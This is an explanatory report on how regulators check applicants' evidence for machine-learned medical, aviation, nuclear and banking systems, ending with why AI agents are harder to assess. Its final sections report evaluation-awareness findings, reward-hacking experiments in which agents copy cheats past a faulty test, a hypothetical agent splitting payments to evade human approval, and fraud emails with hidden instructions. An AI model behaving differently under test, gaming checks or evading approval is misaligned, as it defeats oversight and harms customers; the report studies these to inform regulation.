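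Companies nearly always recall faulty devices without being ordered to. All 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 were voluntary, and the FDA formally requested only one of them. A company that knows the FDA can order a recall has a good reason not to wait for the order. But someone has to notice the fault first, which is harder with a machine-learning system. Manufacturers identified the fault themselves in 96% of those recalls. A nurse can see that a tube is cracked, but when a system misses a case of eye disease, the patient simply appears healthy, so the manufacturer may never hear of the error.

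To order a recall, the FDA also has to find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, tell the company to stop distribution, and offer it a hearing. These requirements would be hard to meet for a model whose accuracy had fallen by a few percentage points. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release, according to the Congressional Research Service.

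The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes in which hand-coded flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. No authority has yet had to ground an aircraft because of a machine-learned component, since none appears to have certified such a component.

### Regulators' own laboratories

Three of the US regulators' research programmes could in principle test a model themselves.

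The FDA's device laboratories have a programme that develops ways to test AI. The programme lists many methods that are still missing, including ways to measure bias, to estimate how uncertain a device's measured performance is, to evaluate algorithms that keep learning, and to monitor devices after release. The laboratories publish what they develop, and FDA's *Science & Engineering Laboratories* describes a catalogue of more than 100 tools, including laboratory methods and phantoms, which are artificial stand-ins for parts of the body. The catalogue is for device developers, so it improves the tests that companies still run themselves.

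Staff at the FAA's technical centre in New Jersey have long done physical testing, which includes burning aircraft seats and batteries and trying out air traffic control equipment. Research on learned systems has been more theoretical. FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, written in the early 2020s, planned a framework with NASA for certifying AI, mainly in air traffic management. It identified a problem for any laboratory: the existing method is to test software repeatedly over its typical range of inputs, but that range is hard to define when the set of inputs is huge or changing. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* continued this kind of work by evaluating methods for checking learned systems, including monitors that watch them during flight, and recommending new standards.

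The NRC has the strongest tradition of checking an applicant's calculations by redoing them. For example, a company has to show that if a pipe breaks and a reactor loses cooling water, the metal around the fuel will generally stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). NRC staff can simulate the same accident in the same reactor with their own program, TRACE, and compare the peak temperatures. In the 1990s the agency also paid for experiments on scaled-down versions of a new Westinghouse reactor, the AP600, in Japan and Oregon.

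These confirmatory calculations work because the NRC can use the laws of physics to calculate the answer independently. No equation predicts which welds a neural network will misjudge, so to check one the NRC would need a copy of the network and its own welds with known flaws. It came close to such a check when Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested TrueFlaw's commercial crack-detection software on replicas of pipe welds, but no plant had asked the NRC to approve the software's use. The NRC's examples of its forward-looking AI research are mostly projects to help with its own work, such as planning inspections and analysing regulatory documents.

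None of the three agencies is publicly known to have run an applicant's learned model when deciding whether to approve it. Reviews are largely confidential, so they may have done so without disclosing it. But if the practice were routine, a public summary such as the FDA's for IDx-DR would probably mention it.

European banking has the closest thing to a routine test. Every year, EU banks with approved capital models must run them on common portfolios chosen by the European Banking Authority, and supervisors investigate banks whose results are unusually low. Supervisors don't need the code or the training data for this, but comparing banks cannot expose a mistake that they all make.

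### The credit union gap

The clearest gap in legal power is at the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which regulates US credit unions, the member-owned lenders that do much of what banks do. The NCUA cannot examine the technology companies that credit unions rely on unless those companies agree.

Few credit unions can afford to develop AI themselves, according to officials and industry representatives interviewed by GAO. Instead, they buy it for uses including loan decisions, stress tests and customer support. Suppose a credit union has bought the personal-loan model that rates self-employed people as too safe. An NCUA examiner may suspect the fault and ask how the supplier chose its training data. If the supplier won't tell the credit union, the NCUA can criticise the credit union for using a model it doesn't understand, but it cannot inspect the supplier to find out.

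The law lets the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises. One examination could uncover a fault that affects every bank using the supplier's product.

GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider giving the NCUA this power, and repeated the recommendation in May 2025. Congress had not acted by February 2025 and appears not to have acted since. In 1998, Congress granted the power temporarily so that the NCUA could check whether suppliers' computers would handle the change to the year 2000. That authority expired at the end of 2001.

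The NCUA's chairman is reluctant to regain the power to examine suppliers. FedScoop's *National Credit Union’s AI regulatory oversight is limited in guidance, authority* reports that Kyle Hauptman warned the auditors of risks, including fewer or worse services for credit unions. A small supplier might leave the market or charge more if it had to deal with federal examiners, but one that also serves banks may already face them. Without the power, the NCUA has to learn about a supplier's model through hundreds of customers who know little more about it than the agency does.

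The OCC made 17 findings on AI, while GAO counted one comparable NCUA document, plus a letter to a credit union about a program that instantly approved loans without steps such as checking income. The difference may reflect the NCUA's weak position, or just the smaller industry it oversees.

Other regulators may soon face a similar problem. According to slides from the FDA's laboratories, one challenge with devices that use generative AI is that the device maker may not control the underlying model. The FDA can demand records from device makers, but a company that sells a general-purpose language model may not count as one.

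### How much testing would be enough

Even a regulator with every legal power and a good laboratory cannot establish very low failure rates by testing alone.

As with the traffic detector, if *n* independent cases produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

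| Claim | Test needed with no failures | Test needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 failure in 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases | 4,700 cases |
| Less than 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 300,000 hours | 470,000 hours |
| Less than 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

A company could support the first claim, but for an eye test it would need a large trial. If a failure means missing someone with the disease, all 3,000 cases have to be people who have it. About a quarter of participants in the IDx-DR trial had the disease, so a trial with the same mix would need more than 12,000 people.

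The second claim would take years to check. If 100 small aircraft carried a detector and each flew 150 hours a year, they would need 20 years to collect 300,000 hours. The developer would surely retrain the network long before then, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each new version. Earlier hours are still useful evidence to a regulator if the change was small, but nobody has a reliable way to work out how useful.

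The third claim, one failure in a billion flight hours, is impractical to test. It is roughly the limit that aviation authorities set for failures that could destroy a large airliner, and a thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 340 years to support it. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary software in 1993. Authorities have never asked for such a test. They assess hardware by combining the known failure rates of its parts, and they rely on how strictly the developer worked when they assess written software. Learning assurance is supposed to let them judge neural networks by the developer's work too, but it has no track record yet.

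Engineers often reach very low failure rates by adding a backup. Two detectors that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. But the failures of two cameras facing the same low sun are not independent. If one in 1,000 of the first detector's failures also disabled the second, they would fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times the allowed rate of once in a billion hours.

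To reach a joint failure rate of one in a billion hours, the second detector must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 of the cases where the first fails. By the same rule, showing this takes 30,000 failures of the first detector with the second still working. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that requires 3 billion hours of flying, as many as before. The backup reduces testing time only if engineers can cause the failures deliberately or give a physical reason why the two devices won't fail together, such as one of them using radar.

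A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could simulate 3 billion hours in about four months, but the result would apply only to the simulator's weather, cameras and aircraft. If real fog scatters light in a way the simulator leaves out, the simulated hours would not show how the system handles that effect.

Real tests can also understate the miss rate when their conditions differ from those in use. Suppose a detector gets through 3,000 encounters without a miss, but only 30 of them were at dusk. The developer can fairly claim a miss rate below one in 1,000 for that mix. For dusk alone, the limit is 3/30, or 10%, and for snow, if the test included none, it is 100%. If buyers fly a fifth of their encounters at dusk, the detector could miss 2% of all aircraft, 20 times the claimed rate, even though the developer tested honestly and calculated correctly.

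Repeating the whole test would therefore be a poor use of a regulator's laboratory. Another 3,000 encounters in the same mix would lower the limit for dusk only from 10% to 5%, while 300 encounters at dusk would lower it to about 1% with a tenth of the work. To run the dusk test, the regulator needs a working copy of the detector and the applicant's data, to find out how few of the original encounters were at dusk.

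## How far decisions rest on the applicant's evidence

Regulators in all five sectors work mainly from applicant evidence, meaning data, tests and arguments that the party seeking approval produced or paid for. For example, few of a traffic detector's test encounters may have taken place at dusk, but the regulator learns this only if the company reports the number or a reviewer thinks to ask.

Much of this reliance on the applicant is unavoidable. Daedalean flew the aircraft that collected its pictures, and a bank has its own borrowers' repayment records. The applicant also has the working system, and usually employs more people who understand it than the regulator does.

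Where a product needs approval, the law also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If the evidence doesn't show whether an eye test works, the FDA can refuse to approve it, and the company has to do more work. If the FDA had to prove that products were unsafe, it would have to pay for the trials itself, and companies would benefit from knowing as little as possible about their products' faults.

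The drawback is that the applicant makes choices that affect the result. It usually proposes what counts as a correct answer and which cases to test, and it may have several sets of results to choose from when it writes its report.

### Who checks the evidence

| Who checks | Who pays them | Who chooses them | What they usually examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency reviewers | The public and industry fees | The agency | The applicant's reports, with more data on request |
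| Notified bodies (EU medical devices) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, from a list of designated bodies | The technical file and the company's procedures |
| Company staff acting for the FAA | The manufacturer, which employs them | The manufacturer, with the FAA's approval | Designs, analyses and tests, from inside the company |
| Classification societies | The shipowner or builder | The shipowner or builder, from those the flag state accepts | Plans, simulations and the ship itself |
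| A bank's validators | The bank | The bank | The model and its data, unless a vendor withholds them |

The people with the best access to the evidence tend to be the least independent. A Boeing engineer acting for the FAA can watch a simulator test, while an FDA reviewer does not work for the company but has only its account of a test. A bank's validators are a partial exception, because the bank loses money if its loan model is wrong and so has a reason to want strict validation. It has less reason to want this for a model that lowers its capital requirement.

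For most medical devices, Europe has no equivalent of the FDA's reviewers. A company that wants to sell an eye test there hires a notified body, usually a private firm, which a national authority has designated to check devices before sale. The notified body audits the company's procedures, reads the technical file and issues the certificate. The authority supervises the notified body and can act against a dangerous product later, but it does not normally review the product first.

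This arrangement failed with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system, but the company was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone and hiding the silicone before announced visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that the company's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to examine such records or make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs of a problem.

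EU law now requires surprise visits at least once every five years. It also makes shopping around for a lenient notified body harder, because a manufacturer cannot apply to two at once and must declare any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused.

### Recalls of AI devices

Companies often publish only thin evidence for their AI devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) found that companies had reported a clinical study for only half of the devices it examined. Fewer than a third of those studies gave separate results for men and women. If thin evidence lets faulty products through, recalls should be more common among devices with thin evidence.

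*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) checked 950 FDA-authorised AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%). The study counted 182 recalls in total, because some devices had several and a recall that covered two devices counted twice.

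Of these recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices overall. Wrong diagnoses or measurements led to 109 of them. When the study ended, companies had not resolved 108 recalls, including 20 that were more than three years old.

The researchers then checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device mentioned any clinical validation, on old records or new patients. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose summaries mentioned none (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical field and whether clearance came before 2020.

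A clinical study might have caught some of these faults, but the association between missing validation and recalls does not prove it. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. If scanner makers seldom publish a separate test of the AI inside, a scanner recalled for a mechanical fault would add to the apparent effect of missing validation.

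A recall also requires someone to notice a fault and act on it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies may also sell more units and track complaints better, so some of their recalls may reflect good monitoring. A company may also have validated its device even if the public summary doesn't mention it.

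Ren and colleagues followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. Recalls were again more common among devices without a clinical study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%), but the gap was much smaller after adjusting for hardware and other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the difference between them.

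That analysis may have overcorrected, because it also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after approval. If poor testing leads to faults, faults to reports and reports to recalls, then adjusting for the reports removes part of the effect the analysis was meant to measure.

Anyone can check the numbers in the JAMA Health Forum study against the FDA's public records, so it matters little that the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) it "is not able to confirm" them. A bigger limitation is that neither study measured how often the software was wrong in a clinic, which an outside test can do.

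### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, also offers them a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients do better if treatment starts early. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model although it had not gone through FDA review. Companies have often treated such tools as decision support. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, provided clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves.

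*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 paper from the University of Michigan, reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The test measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

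At the alert threshold examined, the model caught only a third of sepsis cases. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the two results differed. Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored any score produced after a clinician had acted. Antibiotics were one of the model's inputs, so it could do well in Epic's test partly by detecting treatment for an infection that a doctor already suspected.

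Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. A regulator might therefore have found nothing false in Epic's figures. The regulator would have had to ask whether the model warned doctors of anything they didn't already know.

Epic's figures for its other models have not all matched the results of outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined those results. A model that predicts when patients will deteriorate scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. One that predicts death scored 0.76 against Epic's 0.89, although two of its three outside tests covered only cancer patients, among whom it may be harder to tell who will die.

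In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores.

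| Version | Epic's AUC | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan in 2021; 0.65 in three studies combined by Patel and colleagues |
| Revised | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems (Wong and colleagues); 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis (Dutta and colleagues) |

The new version is clearly better, and Epic's figures for it are about right, but it still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 to 37 across health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts to handle.

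It is less clear how much warning the new version gives. Wong and colleagues found that it performed only slightly worse when they counted just the scores from before clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis. But at Mass General Brigham, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when researchers excluded every score from after a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, often an early sign that sepsis is suspected.

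In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

The FDA now reviews at least some sepsis software. According to *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a note from the law firm Katten, the agency's January 2026 guidance suggests that developers should expect device regulation for tools that give urgent instructions or do not show their reasoning. In April 2026 the agency cleared a sepsis tool from another company, Bayesian Health, almost 14 months after receiving the submission (FDA, 2026).

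Hospitals are about to lose a source of information about tools that the FDA has not reviewed. Since January 2025, federally certified records software has had to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool it offers, including its training data and how the developer validated it (Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). A rule issued in October 2026 removes this requirement (Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). The health department's technology office presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

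Such a label is still evidence from the applicant, and Epic's own information sheet had reported the higher accuracy figures. But a hospital that knows how a developer defined sepsis has a chance of spotting the problem before buying the tool.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The case is about delegation, in which the regulator lets a company's own staff check the evidence on its behalf. It does not involve machine learning, because programmers had written the flight-control software.

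The software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, in which it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees each time the software activated.

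Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing this change. The transport department's inspector general found that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them.

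In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. According to a House of Representatives investigation, several Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency.

The FAA could have learned more by asking. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modest addition to an existing system, and the agency's engineers concentrated on other parts of the aircraft. They accepted the four-second assumption, which was consistent with FAA guidance, without finding out how pilots would cope when a failed sensor set off several alarms at once. They first reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people, while about 1,500 Boeing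 employees acted for the agency.

Congress changed the law in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The maker of an airliner must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail, and must keep that information current. The FAA has to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the company may not interfere with that employee's work. Before the FAA delegates findings about a critical feature, it has to check the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

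The FAA has since done more of the work itself. In August 2026 it approved another version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, after "almost a decade" of review. The agency says it "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026).

A learned system could go wrong in the same way as MCAS. If a company retrained a detector after completing its safety analysis, the analysis would describe a model that was no longer on the aircraft. The company's staff would be the first to know, and might be the only people who did. The disclosure rule would not cover PilotEye, because the rule applies to airliners and PilotEye only advises the pilots of small aircraft.

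### The case against testing everything again

Regulators could avoid relying on applicants by repeating every important test, but this would be slow and expensive. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do the certification work it delegated. The FDA's device centre received nearly 22,000 submissions of all kinds in 2025. Repeating the IDx-DR trial would have required it to recruit another 900 patients, while people who might have been tested with IDx-DR went without.

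Much of this effort would go into confirming results that were already right, as Epic's were for its deterioration model. Repeating a test can also miss the real problem. If a regulator had rerun Epic's test of the original sepsis model with the same definition of sepsis, it would probably have got about the same score.

These are good reasons not to repeat everything, but they don't justify accepting a company's report unchecked. Some checks would catch many of the same faults and cost much less.

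### Checks that cost less

A regulator could test the model on data that the developer has never seen. For an eye test, the FDA or a laboratory working for it could keep 100 sets of photographs from people known to have the disease. The company would send in its frozen model, and the laboratory would run it and report only whether it passed.

Even such a small test can expose a gap as large as the one between IDx-DR's laboratory and trial results. Suppose a company claims its model detects 97% of cases, and the laboratory passes the model if it misses no more than seven cases in 100. A model that really detects 97% would fail about 1% of the time, and one that detects 87% would pass about 4% of the time. The laboratory could use the same photographs to test other companies' products, which would spread the cost of collecting them.

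The laboratory would have to limit the number of attempts, as a change control plan should. If a company submitted ten models that each detected 87% of cases, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 36%. The photographs would also have to suit the places where doctors will use the test. Epic's sepsis scores meant different things at different hospitals, so one national dataset would not have been enough. A hospital can check how a model performs on its own patients by first running it without using the results in their care, as Mass General Brigham did.

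Another inexpensive check is to audit the original records instead of the company's summary. If one in 20 labels in a dataset is wrong, an auditor who examines 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the records include patient identifiers, a computer can quickly find people who appear in both the training and test data. The auditor should also ask for a list of every test the company ran, including those it left out of the submission. A complete list would have included Boeing's 2012 simulator test.

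Regulators can also require companies to report problems after approval. Device makers already have to report certain injuries and malfunctions, but these reports provide little information about most AI products. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no reports for 826 of the 903 devices they studied. Many of those devices probably work well, but if a device misses a case of disease and nobody notices, the error goes unreported.

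A company could look for such misses by paying specialists to examine a random sample of people with negative results. In the IDx-DR trial, about 4% of people with negative results had the disease, so a sample of 300 would contain about 13 missed cases. If the software's sensitivity fell from 87% to 70% among similar patients, the number would rise to about 29, which would be hard to overlook. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and such a sample would be one way.

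The regulator also has to act on what it learns. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the MCAS software wasn't fixed. It told airlines to remind pilots how to respond if MCAS malfunctioned, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second plane crashed before the new software was ready. When approving a learned model, the regulator could set the miss rate at which the company must withdraw it, so that the limit doesn't have to be negotiated after people have been harmed.

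## Why AI agents are harder to assess

A regulator can set a maximum miss rate for an aircraft detector because another aircraft is either present or not. Failure is harder to define for an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, and even harder to test for.

### An agent that pays bills

Suppose a bank offers small businesses an agent that pays their bills. The owner of a bakery tells it to pay suppliers on time and keep at least €5,000 in the account. One morning's work might go like this:

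1. The agent searches the bakery's email and finds an invoice for €1,840 from a flour mill.
2. It compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note.
3. The invoice gives a new account number, so the agent writes to the mill to ask whether the number is right. The mill's own agent replies that it is.
4. Paying both the mill and the electricity company that day would take the balance below €5,000, so the agent postpones the electricity bill.
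5. It pays the mill through the bank's payment software and leaves itself a note about the electricity bill.

A language model makes these choices. The bank rents the model from an AI company and adds its own instructions, access to email and payments, and saved notes from earlier days.

AI agents are harder to test than detectors because an agent's actions change the inputs it receives next. A tester can run any detector on the same million stored pictures of the sky, since its answer to one picture doesn't affect the next. Mornings at a bakery can't be stored this way to test an agent that manages it. The flour mill's reply depends on what the agent asked, and tomorrow's balance depends on which bills the agent postponed today.

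Each of the five tests of competence is therefore harder to pass for the agent:

| Test | Frozen aircraft detector | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Take a submission to a decision | One product with one function | Possibly no submission, since most bank systems need no approval |
| Have staff who can question the model | Specialists in images and statistics | Also specialists in fraud, software security and interacting agents |
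| Obtain the model and data | From the applicant and its supplier | Model from the AI company; instructions, tools and records from the bank |
| Test it independently | Run it on new pictures | Build a copy of the bank's systems, with invented customers, suppliers and fraudsters |
| Follow changes | New versions of the network | New models, instructions, settings and tools, and changes to other firms' agents |

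A US bank examiner might first see this agent after it had been paying bills for months. The April 2026 guidance on model risk does not cover agents, so the examiner would also have to work out what good documentation for an agent should include.

### An operational domain without clear limits

An auditor can check how many of an aircraft detector's test pictures show the conditions it is meant for. This kind of check is harder for an agent that handles a bakery's payments, because the agent has to deal with whatever people send to the bakery, such as a photograph of a crumpled receipt, an invoice in Turkish or a complaint that mentions a refund.

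Some of those people will be trying to make the agent fail. A fraudster can send a different email every day until one works, whereas fog doesn't adapt to a detector's weaknesses. The fraudster might claim in one email that the mill has changed banks, and hide instructions to the agent in an attachment to another. Passing 3,000 tests with ordinary invoices would be evidence that the agent rarely fails on ordinary invoices, but almost no evidence of how it would handle an email written to deceive it.

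This undermines one of aviation's main substitutes for reading the code. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's June concept paper, explains that the agency uses the operational domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer shows that an output occurred within conditions it had declared and tested, which works only if someone can specify the limits of those conditions.

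EASA's paper covers AI built for specific jobs and places artificial general intelligence beyond what authorities can currently certify. It includes large language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be. The payments agent is hard to classify on this basis because it has one job but uses a model that can also write poetry or computer code. A reviewer has to consider what the agent could do with its access to email and money, as well as what the bank wants it to do.

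### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to pay a bill and gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all of them right is *p*²⁰. The agent completes 82% of its jobs without an error if *p* is 99%, but only 67% if *p* is 98%. To complete 99% without an error, it could get only about one step in 2,000 wrong.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much consistency current models lose over repeated attempts. They wrote 136 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each. They then asked each of 18 models all 544 questions six times.

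The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew under this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try, but by 29.4 points (63.0% against 92.4%) when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude's refusals to answer accounted for 4.4 of those points.

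The simple formula predicts that GPT-6.2 Astra, with a 97.8% chance of being right each time, would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. An agent's errors could be concentrated in the same way. Most customers might have no trouble while one whose supplier uses an unusual invoice has trouble every month, and an average failure rate would not show this.

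These percentages don't apply directly to payments, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, gave the models no tools and asked for single answers instead of a series of actions. An agent with tools might notice a mistake and correct it. But the kinds of mistake are still relevant. Misreading an image caused 73% of the wrong answers, and many invoices arrive as scans. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Check digits in European account numbers expose nearly all such slips, but payment amounts have none, so the software would accept €1,940 in place of €1,840.

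Averaged across the models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent might handle the same invoice differently on a second run. The aircraft detector would at least repeat its mistake if an investigator ran the same frame again.

A single successful demonstration is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which describes a benchmark for agents that work with others, found that only 79% of individual test runs had the same outcome in all three repetitions. Average scores were much more stable, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between repetitions. A regulator that runs an agent many times can therefore measure its average performance on a fixed set of tasks quite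 precisely.

Testing whole jobs is also more practical than testing every kind of step. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 simulated jobs without a failure support a claim of less than one failure in 100, and 30,000 support less than one in 10,000. Computers could simulate 30,000 mornings at the bakery far more quickly than anyone could stage that many encounters between aircraft. Marking the results is the hard part. Before counting failures, someone has to decide whether postponing the electricity bill was sensible or cost the bakery a late fee the owner would rather have avoided.

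### Agents that recognise a test

In 2015, regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed emissions tests because engineers had written software that detected when a car was being tested and cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly during the test. A language model might also behave differently under test, even if nobody programmed it to.

In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, OpenAI's models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When they did, they covertly broke rules less often, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness accounted for part of the difference. The effect may be larger or smaller in newer models.

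This gives a regulator a reason to distrust good results from an obviously artificial test. An invented bakery is unconvincing if its invoices all come to round numbers and its inbox contains only invoices. The tester could copy the records of real firms, with their permission, and compare the agent's behaviour in the test with the bank's logs of what it did for customers. If the agent asks for confirmation of every new account number in the test but only half of them in service, the test result is a poor guide to how it treats customers.

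### Behaviour that depends on other agents

A model that behaves well alone may not do so in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty.

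In an experiment with one OpenAI model, Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

All of these agents used frozen models, yet the same weights led to honest work in one setting and cheating in another, depending on what the agents had read. When Vaid added one sentence telling agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

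Catching cheats does not necessarily stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents could still see the rejected cheats in the record, and 59 of 172 went on to cheat. They presumably learned a working method from the rejected code.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated stayed at 12%.

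All 3,055 agents in the networks did follow the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A regulator should still be careful about approving a model on that basis. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier version of Claude Opus copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

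Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so nobody knows how often this would happen among payment agents. But similar conditions could arise at a bank. Suppose the bank requires a person to approve any payment above €10,000 and forbids agents to split payments to avoid approval. One agent pays a €12,000 invoice in two parts, and the payment software accepts both. If other agents can read the record of that payment, they can see that an agent broke the rule and that the software allowed it.

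An examiner who tested one agent alone would probably miss this. To look for it, they would need to run a group of agents with a shared record, plant a violation and count how many agents copied it. The bakery's agent also deals with agents that the bank doesn't control, such as the mill's. If the mill replaces its agent, the bank's agent may start to behave differently even though the bank has changed nothing.

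### Changes that the bank does not control

A bank that rents another firm's language model, like a device maker that builds on one, may not control when the model changes. The bank may then be unable to test a new version before customers use it.

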